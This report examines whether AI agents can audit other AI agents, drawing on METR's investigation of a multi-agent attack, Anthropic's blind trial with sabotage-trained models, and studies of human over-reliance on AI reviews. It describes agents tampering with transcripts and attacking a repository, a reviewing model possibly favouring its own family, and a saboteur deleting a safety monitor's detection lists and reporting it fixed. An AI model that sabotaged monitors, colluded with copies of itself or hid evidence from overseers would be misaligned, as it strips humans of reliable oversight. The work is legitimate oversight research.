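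Sol may have been so charitable because it had read a great deal of text in which agents justified their actions. It was also the same model as some of those agents, so it may also have favored its own family. Since Sol did most of the analysis, the investigators can't separate these explanations. They could have learned more by giving the same passages to a model from another developer, with and without the attackers' reasoning.

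### Why the investigators could not rule out deception

About 5% of the agents in the attack were also running on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the model had cooperated extensively with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted and outside its task. The investigators were therefore relying on a model that had recently helped other agents do something similar to what they were investigating. They also thought that reading the transcripts might make the model think of colluding with other agents.

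They noticed no specific case of Sol lying in its analysis, but they are not confident they would have detected one. This caution seems justified. If they had checked 100 of the agents' claims at random and found no lies, they could have been 95% confident that less than 3% of all the claims were lies. In a thousand pages with ten claims each, there could still be nearly 300 lies. Their actual checks were less informative, because they mostly checked passages the agents had selected for them. An agent that wanted to mislead them could also have lied only where checking was difficult.

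However, the errors they found are easier to explain without deception. Leaving data out of a figure and inventing differences between datasets had no obvious benefit for the agents under investigation. The mild account of the attack on the repository did favour them, but the second analysis agent openly gave the attackers' approval as its reason. An agent trying to conceal the attackers' guilt would be unlikely to offer such a bad argument. It seems much more likely that the agent had accepted the attackers' view of who was entitled to approve things.

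The analysis agents also helped uncover a lot of damaging information, including the number of agents in the attack and the tampering with transcripts. A reviewer set on protecting the attackers would have had good reason to hide these first. This is evidence against widespread deception, though an agent could still have lied about a few important points. Greenblatt says the team had no strong reason to believe the models it used would try to sabotage the investigation, but doubts that future investigators will be able to say the same.

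To test for deception, the investigators would have needed cases where they already knew the answer. For example, they could have inserted malicious acts into transcripts and told the reviewing agent in some cases that the culprit was a copy of itself. If the agent concealed an act when told this but otherwise described it accurately, it would have shown that it was willing to protect copies of itself. The team had only six days to investigate a complicated attack, which left little time for experiments on its own tools.

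### Poor judgement and what prompting can fix

Even an honest reviewing agent may not recognise which facts matter. METR found in its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 that agents had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human experts. METR notes in its account of the August investigation that agents showed the same weakness when they analysed the Hugging Face transcripts.

Greater technical ability doesn't necessarily remove this weakness. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests. But on a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. A reviewing agent makes the same kinds of choices when it decides what to include in a report.

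Better instructions can help to some extent. The investigators adjusted their prompts as they went and got somewhat better results, and METR thinks different prompting could partly reduce many of the problems. Greenblatt also describes trying to make the agents present their arguments and evidence clearly enough for a person to check, but says their outputs were still often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

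METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors and written substantially more useful and better-calibrated reports. If so, vague prompts can't fully explain the errors. But the comparison is hypothetical, because no researcher could have had enough time to read all these transcripts.

Some failures seem easier to fix with a prompt than others. An evaluator can tell the agent to judge conduct by what the people in charge had permitted, which would address the mistake about "the board". An evaluator can also ask for the passage behind each claim, which makes invented findings easier to catch. It's harder to write an instruction that makes an agent recognise an important event nobody has anticipated. An agent that intended to deceive could also follow all these instructions and still choose passages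 that supported a misleading story.

A prompt also can't remove the limit on how much one agent can read. Greenblatt points out that a single analysis agent could read only a tiny fraction of the transcripts, and that agents may have trouble getting informative analysis from their own sub-agents. A lead agent that writes the final document may therefore unknowingly repeat a sub-agent's mistake. A person who reads only the document can't tell whether the lead agent or a sub-agent made the mistake.

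### Can AI be relied on to police AI?

Some people answer warnings about rogue AI by saying that humanity will have plenty of AI on its own side. In *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, Albergotti (2026), the technology editor of the news site Semafor, argued that the Hugging Face investigation tested this idea in the real world and that the idea "came up short". Albergotti compared the second analysis agent's reasoning to excusing a bank robber because the other robbers had approved the job.

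A sceptic can go further and argue that if reviewing models ever sympathised with the models they review, they would produce reassuring reports in the very cases where people most need a warning. An investigation that relied on them might then look much like a successful one. METR can't rule this out even for its own investigation, which supports the sceptic's argument. This is a good reason not to let an agent's report settle whether another agent is dangerous.

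It gives less support to the broader claim that AI is no use for the job. METR says that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI, and that the agents let the team understand the incident dramatically faster. More time would have helped, but not enough to replace the agents. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate Anthropic's incidents for an initial eight weeks. Reading the Hugging Face transcripts in full in eight weeks would take about 200 people working full time, assuming one million tokens each.

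The agents were indispensable but not necessarily reliable. The investigators could check some of their work without having to trust them. The transcripts did not include times for individual actions, so the agents helped build a method to estimate them from the places where a time did appear. The investigators tested the method by hiding known times and checking how well it recovered them. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates for those were accurate to within a few minutes.

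This test didn't depend on Sol being honest or having good judgement. It showed that estimates could be hours off when a transcript had few known times, and the worst error was about nine hours. There was no equivalent test for the agents' accounts of why the attackers had acted as they did.

The investigation also tested analysis after the event rather than policing in the usual sense, since Sol had no opportunity to stop the attack. It had to help explain several days of activity by more than a thousand agents, which is much harder than noticing that one of them is breaking into another company's computers. A monitor that only had to notice the break-in might have done better, but the case provides no evidence either way.

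Greenblatt concludes from the investigation that people don't have good ways to understand and oversee large groups of agents. The analysis agents were about as capable as the agents in the incident, but using them for oversight still wasn't easy. Greenblatt also thinks the difficulty of oversight is growing faster than the help that better models provide. One investigation can't establish that trend, but it does show that having reviewers as capable as the agents they review isn't enough.

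The fifth premise is therefore safest for findings that people can check against a passage or a known fact, and weakest for an agent's account of motives or its report that nothing happened. One of METR's more reassuring conclusions, that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to evade detection by humans, relies heavily on sweeps by Sol. A reviewer that sympathises with the agents is especially likely to overlook this kind of behaviour. METR acknowledges that the sweeps can't rule out significantly stronger examples, particularly if there were only a few. OpenAI was running separate monitoring systems to look for severe deception and told the investigators that it had found nothing notable so far. This is somewhat reassuring, provided that those systems did not share Sol's bias.

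## What human reviewers add and what they can check

The sixth premise is that people can check an agent's report well enough to decide what to do. A report on thousands of test conversations summarizes other summaries, and the person who approves it has time to read only a few of the conversations themselves. Anthropic tested this arrangement on models whose faults it already knew.

### A blind trial with three saboteurs

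In January 2026, Treutlein and colleagues published a test of whether Anthropic's pre-release audit would catch a model that was trying to sabotage the company.

The researchers started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had knowledge of Anthropic's internal code and projects. They instructed it to sabotage the company's work, recorded its responses to real internal tasks, and trained copies on those records with the instructions removed. Two copies were trained on subtle sabotage and a third on attempts to do as much damage as possible. One of the first two was also trained on invented documents in which Claude turns against Anthropic after seeing it commit serious safety violations. The two benign models were the starting model and a copy trained on documents based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

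Petri then produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions, using the same settings as a real audit. Samuel Bowman, a researcher who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to decide which of the five models were saboteurs. That left at most three and a half seconds per transcript, so Bowman had to use the agent's scores to choose what to read.

Bowman classified all five models correctly and put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs. In one incriminating transcript, the model had to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. The model deleted the monitor's lists of suspicious phrases, so the monitor could no longer detect anything, and then said it was fixed.

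The agent's own report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, the one trained to do maximum damage. Bowman caught the other two by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying behaviour.

Bowman put the chance of sabotage above zero but below 50% for each benign model. The starting model had given a clearly false report while acting as a monitor. Bowman looked for a second clear case but found none. A real audit would have followed this up, so the trial shows that Bowman could rank the models correctly, but not that a benign model would pass without further work.

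### How the evidence disappeared

The agent almost always flagged the sabotage correctly in its scores and summaries for individual transcripts, but it left these findings out of its overall report, and they had little effect on the averages.

A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose that 2,100 transcripts have an average score of 2 for misbehaviour, and that five of them then score 10 instead of 2. The average rises by

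5 × (10 − 2) / 2,100 ≈ 0.02

Even with only 420 transcripts, the rise would be less than 0.1, which ordinary variation can easily hide. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, two equally well-behaved models could differ by about 0.09 by chance. Producing a difference that large would take about 24 transcripts with a score of 10.

Minor misbehaviour can also outweigh sabotage in an average. A harmless but erratic model that scored 3 instead of 2 in one of 20 transcripts would raise its average by 0.05, more than twice as much as the five acts of sabotage. Something like this probably happened in the trial, because all five models often behaved erratically.

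A report therefore needs to preserve information that an average removes:

- It should give the number of transcripts at each score, with the same figures for a comparison model. In the example, the number of transcripts scoring 10 goes from zero to five, which is much easier to notice than a rise of 0.02.
- It should include the most serious transcripts for each kind of behaviour. Bowman found many of the incriminating ones under "unprompted bizarre behavior", a category that someone looking only for sabotage might have skipped.
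- It should break results down by type of task. If all five cases came from a group of 100 coding tasks, the average for that group would rise by 0.4.
- It should list the serious flags that the agent left out of its summary, with a reason for each, so that a person can check whether the agent was right to drop them.

Auditors still need averages to detect some faults. A model that deliberately does slightly worse work may never produce an incriminating transcript, because each poor result looks like an honest mistake. Treutlein and colleagues say an auditor might have to compare the model's average performance across many tasks, which they had not seen their agents do effectively.

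### What the trial leaves open

The trial had only one human auditor, Bowman, an expert who knew to look for sabotage. Another auditor might have done worse, and so might Bowman in a real audit, where nobody knows which fault to look for. The researchers also didn't test a person working without the agent, so the trial can't show how much the agent contributed. It must have contributed a lot, since finding the incriminating transcripts meant searching through thousands.

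The saboteurs were easier to catch than a careful one would be, because they had no training in hiding from an audit and sometimes sabotaged coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic. Even so, Bowman missed some evidence. When the researchers gave one saboteur the opening words "The next time I'm deployed", it continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities into Anthropic's code.

The benign models made the agent's job harder because they behaved worse than Anthropic's released Claude models. Treutlein and colleagues say the agent would have succeeded alone if the benign models had behaved as well as the released Sonnet 4.5. But an auditor who only compared all five models with the released one would have found that the benign ones also scored significantly higher for misalignment, and might have accused them too. Humans distinguished sabotage from general bad behaviour, and a company will need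 them to do so whenever the model under test is somewhat erratic.

### How auditors share the work with agents

Bowman chose how to use the agent's results. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, September 2026), a study from Carnegie Mellon University, eBay and other institutions, looks at how to divide an audit between people and agents. The researchers drafted a division based on earlier research, then revised it in 15 meetings over four months with three practitioners who had audited AI systems in online retail.

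| Activity | Agent's part | Person's part |
|---|---|---|
| Explore | Suggests messages that might provoke a failure | Chooses, edits or ignores them |
| Inspect | None | Reads the target's replies and decides what to try next |
| Reflect | Flags possible failures | Accepts or rejects the flags |
| Report | Drafts a report | Edits and submits it |
| Synthesise | Groups the reports | None |
| Review | None | Decides which findings matter |

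Only people decided which findings deserved action and how to continue a test after seeing the reply. Practitioners helped shape this design, so it doesn't show how most companies divide the work.

Seventy-one students then tested a shopping assistant for 12 minutes with the agents and 12 minutes without them. With the agents, their average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and they tried a wider range of attacks. But the students themselves decided what counted as a success while they could see an agent's verdict, so some of the increase may be due to more generous judging.

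Finally, the researchers interviewed four practitioners who evaluate AI systems for online retail. They wanted to know when the agent's attack strategies were last updated, whether these included current techniques, and why the agent had proposed a particular test. One worried that generated tests would become too similar. Another said the work had changed and that "our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents."

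They also wanted to see what the audit had covered and to replay a successful attack after a repair. They disagreed about what to read first. One started with the most severe failures, another with the most frequent, and a third with privacy, fairness and policy problems, however rare they were. A summary that ranks findings in only one way may make it hard for some readers to find what they need.

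### Do people rely too much on AI reviews?

Giving people the final decision doesn't ensure that they use it. In the study by Park and colleagues, the students submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports without changing a word. When the agent flagged a failure, they recorded the same type of failure 96% of the time. This looks like over-reliance, though the agent may often have been right. The agent flagged 275 of 310 exchanges, but the students counted only 51 as successful attacks, so they seem to have rejected many of its verdicts while keeping its failure labels.

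Experiments with known errors give clearer evidence. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers reviewed programs with planted faults, either from scratch or starting from a review by GPT-4. The GPT-4 reviews identified 42% of the faults on average. Developers who started from these reviews found a median of 50%, the same as those who worked from scratch. Those given a GPT-4 review looked mainly at the places it flagged. They reported a larger number of minor problems but not of serious ones, and they saved no time.

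GPT-4 is an old model, and a better reviewer would help more. In another part of the experiment, the developers received a review that listed every planted fault, and they usually kept the full list. This saved them no time, because they had to understand and check each comment. A good AI review can therefore improve the result, but people tend to find little that it leaves out. Tufano and colleagues suggest that companies show human reviewers the AI's review only after they have submitted their own comments.

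What the AI shows people also matters. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked crowd workers to check facts in AI-written sentences. On the 280 sentences where an AI fact-checker was least confident, they compared workers who saw different parts of its output:

| What the workers saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
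| No AI output | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no AI output |

Seeing the AI's verdict and reasoning made workers more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong. Seeing only the evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. But this benefit may not last. In a later round, when the workers had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and seeing the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate.

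*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on harder questions. Showing people an AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could have been due to chance.

People's confidence in their checking is a poor guide to its quality. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people worked with a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. When the fault passed the basic automatic checks, they found and fixed it in only 28 of 71 cases. They rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of the cases they missed. They spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on the others, though they presumably spent some of the extra time fixing it.

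A clearer display can add to reviewers' false confidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record people use to check an agent's work. Twelve participants found errors faster with the new version, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident when they missed an error. In tests of several designs, people often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable.

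None of these experiments involved safety experts reading an alignment audit, and experts may well be more careful. In *Looks Fine to Me*, advanced programmers resolved 57% of the hidden faults, compared with 17% for beginners. That still left over two fifths unresolved, so an expert's approval isn't enough to support the sixth premise. The premise is much more plausible when experts read the original transcripts, as Bowman did, though it then matters which transcripts they read.

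### Where to spend the reading time

Suppose a reviewer has time to read 60 of 2,100 transcripts, and five of the 2,100 contain sabotage.

A reviewer who reads a random sample of 60 transcripts has only about a 13% chance of seeing at least one of the five sabotaged ones. If all 60 are clean, the reviewer can be 95% confident only that sabotage affects less than about 5% of transcripts, or roughly 100 of them. Random reading is still useful because it doesn't depend on the agent's scores, so it can reveal a fairly common fault that the agent fails to recognise.

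Reading the 60 highest-scoring transcripts would probably find all five if the agent had scored them correctly. Bowman recovered evidence missing from the summary by reading transcripts, which also exposes false alarms. But reading only the highest-scoring transcripts can't reveal misbehaviour that the agent scored as harmless.

A reviewer can combine the two methods by reading, for example, 30 of the 100 highest-scoring transcripts and 30 of the other 2,000. To estimate how common a fault is, the reviewer then has to weight the results, because each transcript read from the first group represents about 3 and each from the second about 67. One serious case among the low scores would therefore suggest that the agent has missed many more. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026), a study of written instructions for AI agents, likewise oversampled rare categories and corrected for this afterwards.

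People can find one agent's mistakes, as well as unclear rules, by checking cases where reviewing agents disagree, but this won't expose an error that all the agents share. A related method is to send people the cases where the AI is least confident. In the fact-checking study, this raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when people also saw the evidence. But auditors most need help with deception tasks, and on the ones that Xu and colleagues used, the AI's confidence didn't indicate whether it was right. The method would have been no better there than choosing cases at random.

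Disagreement between people is also less informative if they have all read the same AI review. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small test in which four people read the same AI critique of a research paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original human reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are too few to prove anything, but we would expect a narrower range if the critique had influenced them all.

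The slowest method is to take a claim that the decision depends on and work it out again from the raw records. To check a claim that the target never sabotaged a task without prompting, for example, the reviewer could search the recorded file changes for deletions and disabled checks, then compare the results with the report. This can catch omitted data, invented findings and counting mistakes. METR's investigators had trouble with such errors partly because they mostly checked passages the agents had selected.

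The raw record must also come from a source other than the agent's own account. In one of the tests by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, an agent wrote in its log that it had added three items to an online shopping cart. The participant read the log and believed it, but the cart contained only two. The participant could have caught the mistake in seconds by looking at the cart, but not by rereading the log. Most claims take longer to check, so a reviewer can verify only a few of them this way.

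*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) notes that there is no widely adopted method for deciding how many items need human review. The experiments on over-reliance suggest ways to get more from the same hours of review. An evaluator can use the agent's scores to select transcripts, mix in some random ones, and hide the scores until the reviewer has reached a verdict. Adding a few transcripts with known faults would measure how many the reviewer misses, and might also keep the reviewer alert. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* caught 12 of 24 hidden faults immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

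## Rules for accepting an agent's findings as evidence

A regulator, insurer or customer usually gets only a report and has to decide how much of it to believe, without being able to open any transcript and rerun any test as the developer's own reviewers can. When an assurance agent did much of the work, these outside readers need four things besides the findings.

- *The agent's version and instructions.* Changing the model or the prompt can change a result completely. Without these details, nobody can repeat the audit or tell whether two reports differ because the targets differ or because the agents do. The details must describe the software as it actually ran. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, mention a package of safeguards that silently failed to load most of its rules, so its name and version number were misleading.
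- *Its record on known faults.* This comes from auditing games and labelled transcripts, and it guards against mistaking a weak search for a sound target. The record should give the detection rate and the false-positive rate together, because an agent that flags everything detects everything.
- *The raw transcripts behind each finding.* These guard against invented findings and against accounts that adopt the target's point of view. The reader needs the surrounding passages as well as the quoted line.
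- *A statement of what the agent did not examine.* This guards against taking a part for the whole.

Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest stating three things: whether the agent finished reading the record, which set of cases the record came from, and what the auditor left out and why. In their example, a company that records the contents of public web pages had to exclude 82 addresses because its tool might have read only part of the page. In 74 of these cases, the tool had stopped at exactly its size limit. The records were accurate and nobody had tampered with them, but they covered only the beginning of each page. An assurance agent that reaches its reading limit halfway through a long transcript can mislead people in the same way.

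### Three claims about one behaviour

Suppose an agent audits a coding model that might disable a failing test instead of fixing the code. The agent could claim that the model did this in a particular run, that it does this in 2% of coding tasks, or that it never does.

One transcript can be enough to show that a behaviour occurred. The reader needs to see what the model did and what its instructions allowed, and needs some reason to think the record is genuine, such as a matching change in the saved files. The testing agent's error rates hardly matter because a person can check the transcript, so even a biased or careless agent can supply good evidence.

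One genuine case of a behavior is almost no evidence of how often it occurs. To accept a claimed rate, the reader needs to know how many tasks the agent examined, how they were chosen, and what happened to runs that crashed or ended in refusal. The reader also needs the agent's error rates to correct the share of transcripts it flagged. Even the corrected rate applies only to tasks like the ones tested.

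No transcript can show that a behavior is absent, so the reader has to rely on the quality of the search, which includes both the tests and the agent's detection rate.

Even a good search can only set a limit on how common the behaviour is. If an agent with detection rate *s* reads *n* transcripts and finds no real case, then with 95% confidence

share of runs affected < about 3 / (*s* × *n*)

For 3,000 transcripts, the limit is about one run in 800 if the detection rate is 80%, and one in 200 if it is 20%. The limit can't be calculated if the detection rate is unknown.

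Readers can use an agent's false-positive rate to check a report that found no problems. An agent that wrongly flags 1% of harmless transcripts should raise about 30 false alarms in 3,000. If it raised no flags, readers should suspect that it wasn't working properly.

A false claim of absence is also easier for a dishonest agent to support than a false claim that something happened, because the agent only has to leave something out rather than invent evidence that a person could look up.

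Auditors can avoid some of these problems by claiming less. In a sample conclusion by Brundage and colleagues, the auditors report only that a three-week evaluation through the model's programming interface found no evidence that the model could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Readers can see from this how long the auditors looked and what access they had. Adding a detection rate would improve the conclusion further.

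### Labels for what an agent knows

*Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, July 2026) proposes that an auditing agent sort its results into confirmed findings, reproducible risks, unknowns and checks that don't apply. Levy and Berger designed the scheme for AI agents that office workers build without engineers. One such agent was handling sensitive work in the legal department of an aerospace company, and nobody there knew how they would tell if it stopped working correctly.

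One auditor checks whether an agent still has the documents, tools, permissions and responsible owner it needs. It reports a missing required document as a confirmed finding. If it can't tell whether the documents are up to date, it reports this as unknown and asks the owner to run a test.

The labels would transfer fairly well to safety testing. A confirmed finding would be a case backed by a transcript. Levy and Berger don't define "reproducible risk" precisely, but it could cover behaviour that testers can produce repeatedly but nobody has seen in real use. "Unknown" is probably the most valuable label, because without it readers could mistake "we didn't check" for "we found nothing". None of the four labels means "absent", so a negative result would need its own entry with the number of tests and the detection rate.

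The evidence for the scheme is thin. Levy and Berger wrote six scenarios, decided the right answers beforehand, and found that the auditor's decisions matched them in all six. Four of the answers were confirmed findings, one was unknown, and one concerned settings that nobody could inspect from outside. None was "reproducible risk" or "not applicable", and the trial didn't measure false positives. The researchers also point out that their auditor can degrade when its model or tools change. One remedy they suggest is to rerun a fixed set of tests on the auditor, which would also keep its record on known faults up to date.

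### Grading the auditor's independence

In September 2026, Ghanem and Al-Bander proposed grading an auditor's independence from 0 to 3 in three respects: who controls the auditor, what technology it shares with the target, and who could have altered the evidence. Auditors are usually described only as independent or not.

| Grade | Control | Shared technology | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The target or its operators review themselves | Same model, prompts, safeguards and tools | The target's own account |
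| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the target can't alter but the company keeping them can |
| 2 | An outside organisation that the audited one pays | Different model family, vendor and tools | Signed logs with an outside witness, so that later changes show |
| 3 | An auditor that a third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays | No shared trained component, or fixed checks that anyone can repeat | Records from secure hardware that proves which software made them |

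The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because one weakness is enough to spoil an audit. An auditor under the company's control may approve anything, an auditor with the target's blind spots will miss what the target misses, and altered records can support any conclusion. A regulator's own auditor would therefore get a 0 if it used the target's model and relied on the target's account of itself.

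A developer might use its current model to audit its next one. If a separate team inside the company runs the audit, it gets a 1 for control. It also gets a 1 for shared technology, because the two models are different versions that run on the same company's tools. That grade could well be 0, since Ghanem and Al-Bander give a 0 to an auditor from the target's own family in their worked example. For evidence, the audit gets a 1 if people check the company's logs and a 0 if they rely on the agent's written report. Its overall grade is therefore 1 at best, which is below the protocol's provisional minimum for high-risk systems of 2 in all three respects.

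Hiring an outside firm would raise only the grade for control. The overall grade would stay the same until the firm also used another developer's model and had access to logs that the company couldn't secretly rewrite. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack had this weakness because its investigators, though from outside OpenAI, used OpenAI's model to read transcripts OpenAI had supplied.

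The protocol also caps the score for shared technology at 1 if either side won't disclose which models and tools it used. It requires the final opinion to be signed by a named person with the authority to refuse, however much of the work agents do.

### How much the grades tell a reader

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated what the grades might mean in practice. They assumed that an auditing agent from the target's own model family shares 90% of the target's misses, so it would catch only 9.9% of the faults that the target missed. They also assumed that an internal team reports 60% of what it catches, so only 5.9% of those faults would be both caught and reported. This figure covers only faults that leave a trace in ordinary logs, and it excludes anything the human auditors find themselves. An outside firm using the same model family would do little better, at 8.9%. An internal team with unrelated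 technology and tamper-proof records would catch and report at least 51.6% of each kind of fault included in the calculation.

These numbers follow from the assumptions and don't measure any real audit, as the researchers emphasise. The assumption about model families looks especially doubtful. They used Kohli's panel of nine judges to derive that models from different vendors share 46% of their misses, but Kohli found that errors were only slightly more correlated within families than between them. If an agent from the target's family shared 46% of its misses instead of 90%, the 5.9% would rise to about 31%. Two copies of one model with the same prompts may well share more of their errors than Kohli's pairs did, so the true figure could lie between 5.9% and 31%. Switching to another vendor's model probably helps less than the calculation suggests.

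The single overall grade also hides large differences between audits. In the same calculation, audits with a grade of 1 catch anywhere from none to 51.6% of the hardest kind of fault. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades. Even perfect grades would show only that particular conflicts and opportunities for tampering were absent, not that the auditor was competent or had asked the right questions.

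### The AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels are broader in scope and grade how confident an audit can make people about a whole company.

| Level | Length and access | What it can't rule out | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several model versions and some internal information | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
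| AAL-2, moderate | Months; internal documents, staff interviews and partial access to how systems work | Sophisticated fraud, secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and the right to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

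At AAL-1, auditors rely mostly on what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they gather direct evidence, for example by repeating some of the company's tests and checking that the model they examined is the one customers use. AAL-4 should be strong enough to verify an agreement between rival countries. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They thought AAL-3 might be feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

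They also want auditors to automate their procedures wherever feasible, so that checks are consistent and continue as systems change. Automated monitoring is essential at the upper levels, where auditors have to follow every significant training run and deployment. They also suggest having AI summarise information that is too sensitive for auditors to see.

This reliance on automation is hard to reconcile with the top level, AAL-4, where auditors have to reach the right conclusion even if well-funded people are trying to fool them. An assurance agent gives those people something else to attack. They could plant misleading text in the records it reads or, if the audited company supplies the model, train it to overlook certain things. An AI summary of secret information is particularly risky because the auditors can't compare it with the original.

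Brundage and colleagues partly anticipate this. At AAL-4, they want several audit teams with no shared dependencies and testers who attack the verification methods themselves. But two teams that use the same model share a dependency, and the companies that need auditing make the most capable models.

The two demands are easier to reconcile for some kinds of automation than others. A program that verifies a cryptographic signature does the same thing every time, and several teams can check it. An agent that decides which of a million log entries look suspicious is much harder to verify. At AAL-4, agents could still look for leads, because inspectors can confirm that something happened without trusting the agent that found it. But an agent's report that nothing happened shouldn't support an AAL-4 conclusion on its own.

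### Laws, standards and funding in late 2026

The UK has concentrated on building an AI assurance profession. In its September 2025 roadmap, the government promised a group of professional and standards bodies that would write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills that assurance work requires, and list the information that auditors need from their clients. The government considered certifying audit methods or accrediting firms, but decided the market wasn't mature enough. It also announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways to find and address the risks of highly capable AI, with the first round due to open in spring 2026. The fund is meant for developing methods. At the estimated prices for AALs, all of it would pay for only a handful of AAL-3 audits for a year.

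In the United States, Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires annual independent audits of major frontier developers, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws about auditors on 9 September. SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" that assess the risks of AI systems. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one or undergo an audit. A company may pay for its own assessment, but the payment can't depend on the result. AB 1405 requires a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from auditing compliance with state law after that. According to the digest in CalMatters'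 *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors must avoid conflicts of interest and provide a signed statement that they followed the law.

OpenAI supported both laws, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), while the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association, objected that they would add to a patchwork of rules. In its comments on SB 813, BSA welcomed late amendments that removed a planned standards commission and state-written minimum standards. The final law therefore deals more with who may audit than with what a good audit must include.

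California may go further. On 18 November, the state published recommendations for compulsory safety standards and independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The recommendations, which are not yet law, would also let the state order an emergency shutdown.

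None of these laws appears to set requirements for audits that AI agents perform. In SB 813, "AI auditor" means a person or organisation that audits AI, not an AI that performs audits. An agent can't be designated as a verification organisation, but nothing in SB 813 prevents an agent from doing most of such an organisation's work.

Ghanem and Al-Bander found similar gaps elsewhere. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems but doesn't require that the logs be protected against tampering. The EU has also postponed the main high-risk obligations until December 2027 or later. ISO/IEC 42006, the international standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, covers the bodies' impartiality but not whether their tools share a model with the system under audit. A UK government toolkit from September 2026 recommends testers from outside the project team, but those testers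 could still be using the same model as the system they test.

Financial auditing has come closest to addressing this problem. In 2025, Britain's Financial Reporting Council found that none of the six largest UK audit firms formally monitored how automated tools affected the quality of their audits. The US regulator of company auditors stresses that people must supervise generative AI. Both regulators were concerned with audits of company accounts, not tests of AI systems.

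Regulators could fill part of the gap without a new law. Under SB 813, organisations applying for designation must describe the technologies, metrics and methods they propose to use, and the agency has until 2028 to decide what else to ask for. It could require applicants that use assurance agents to disclose the agents' versions and prompts, their error rates on known faults, and what they do not examine.
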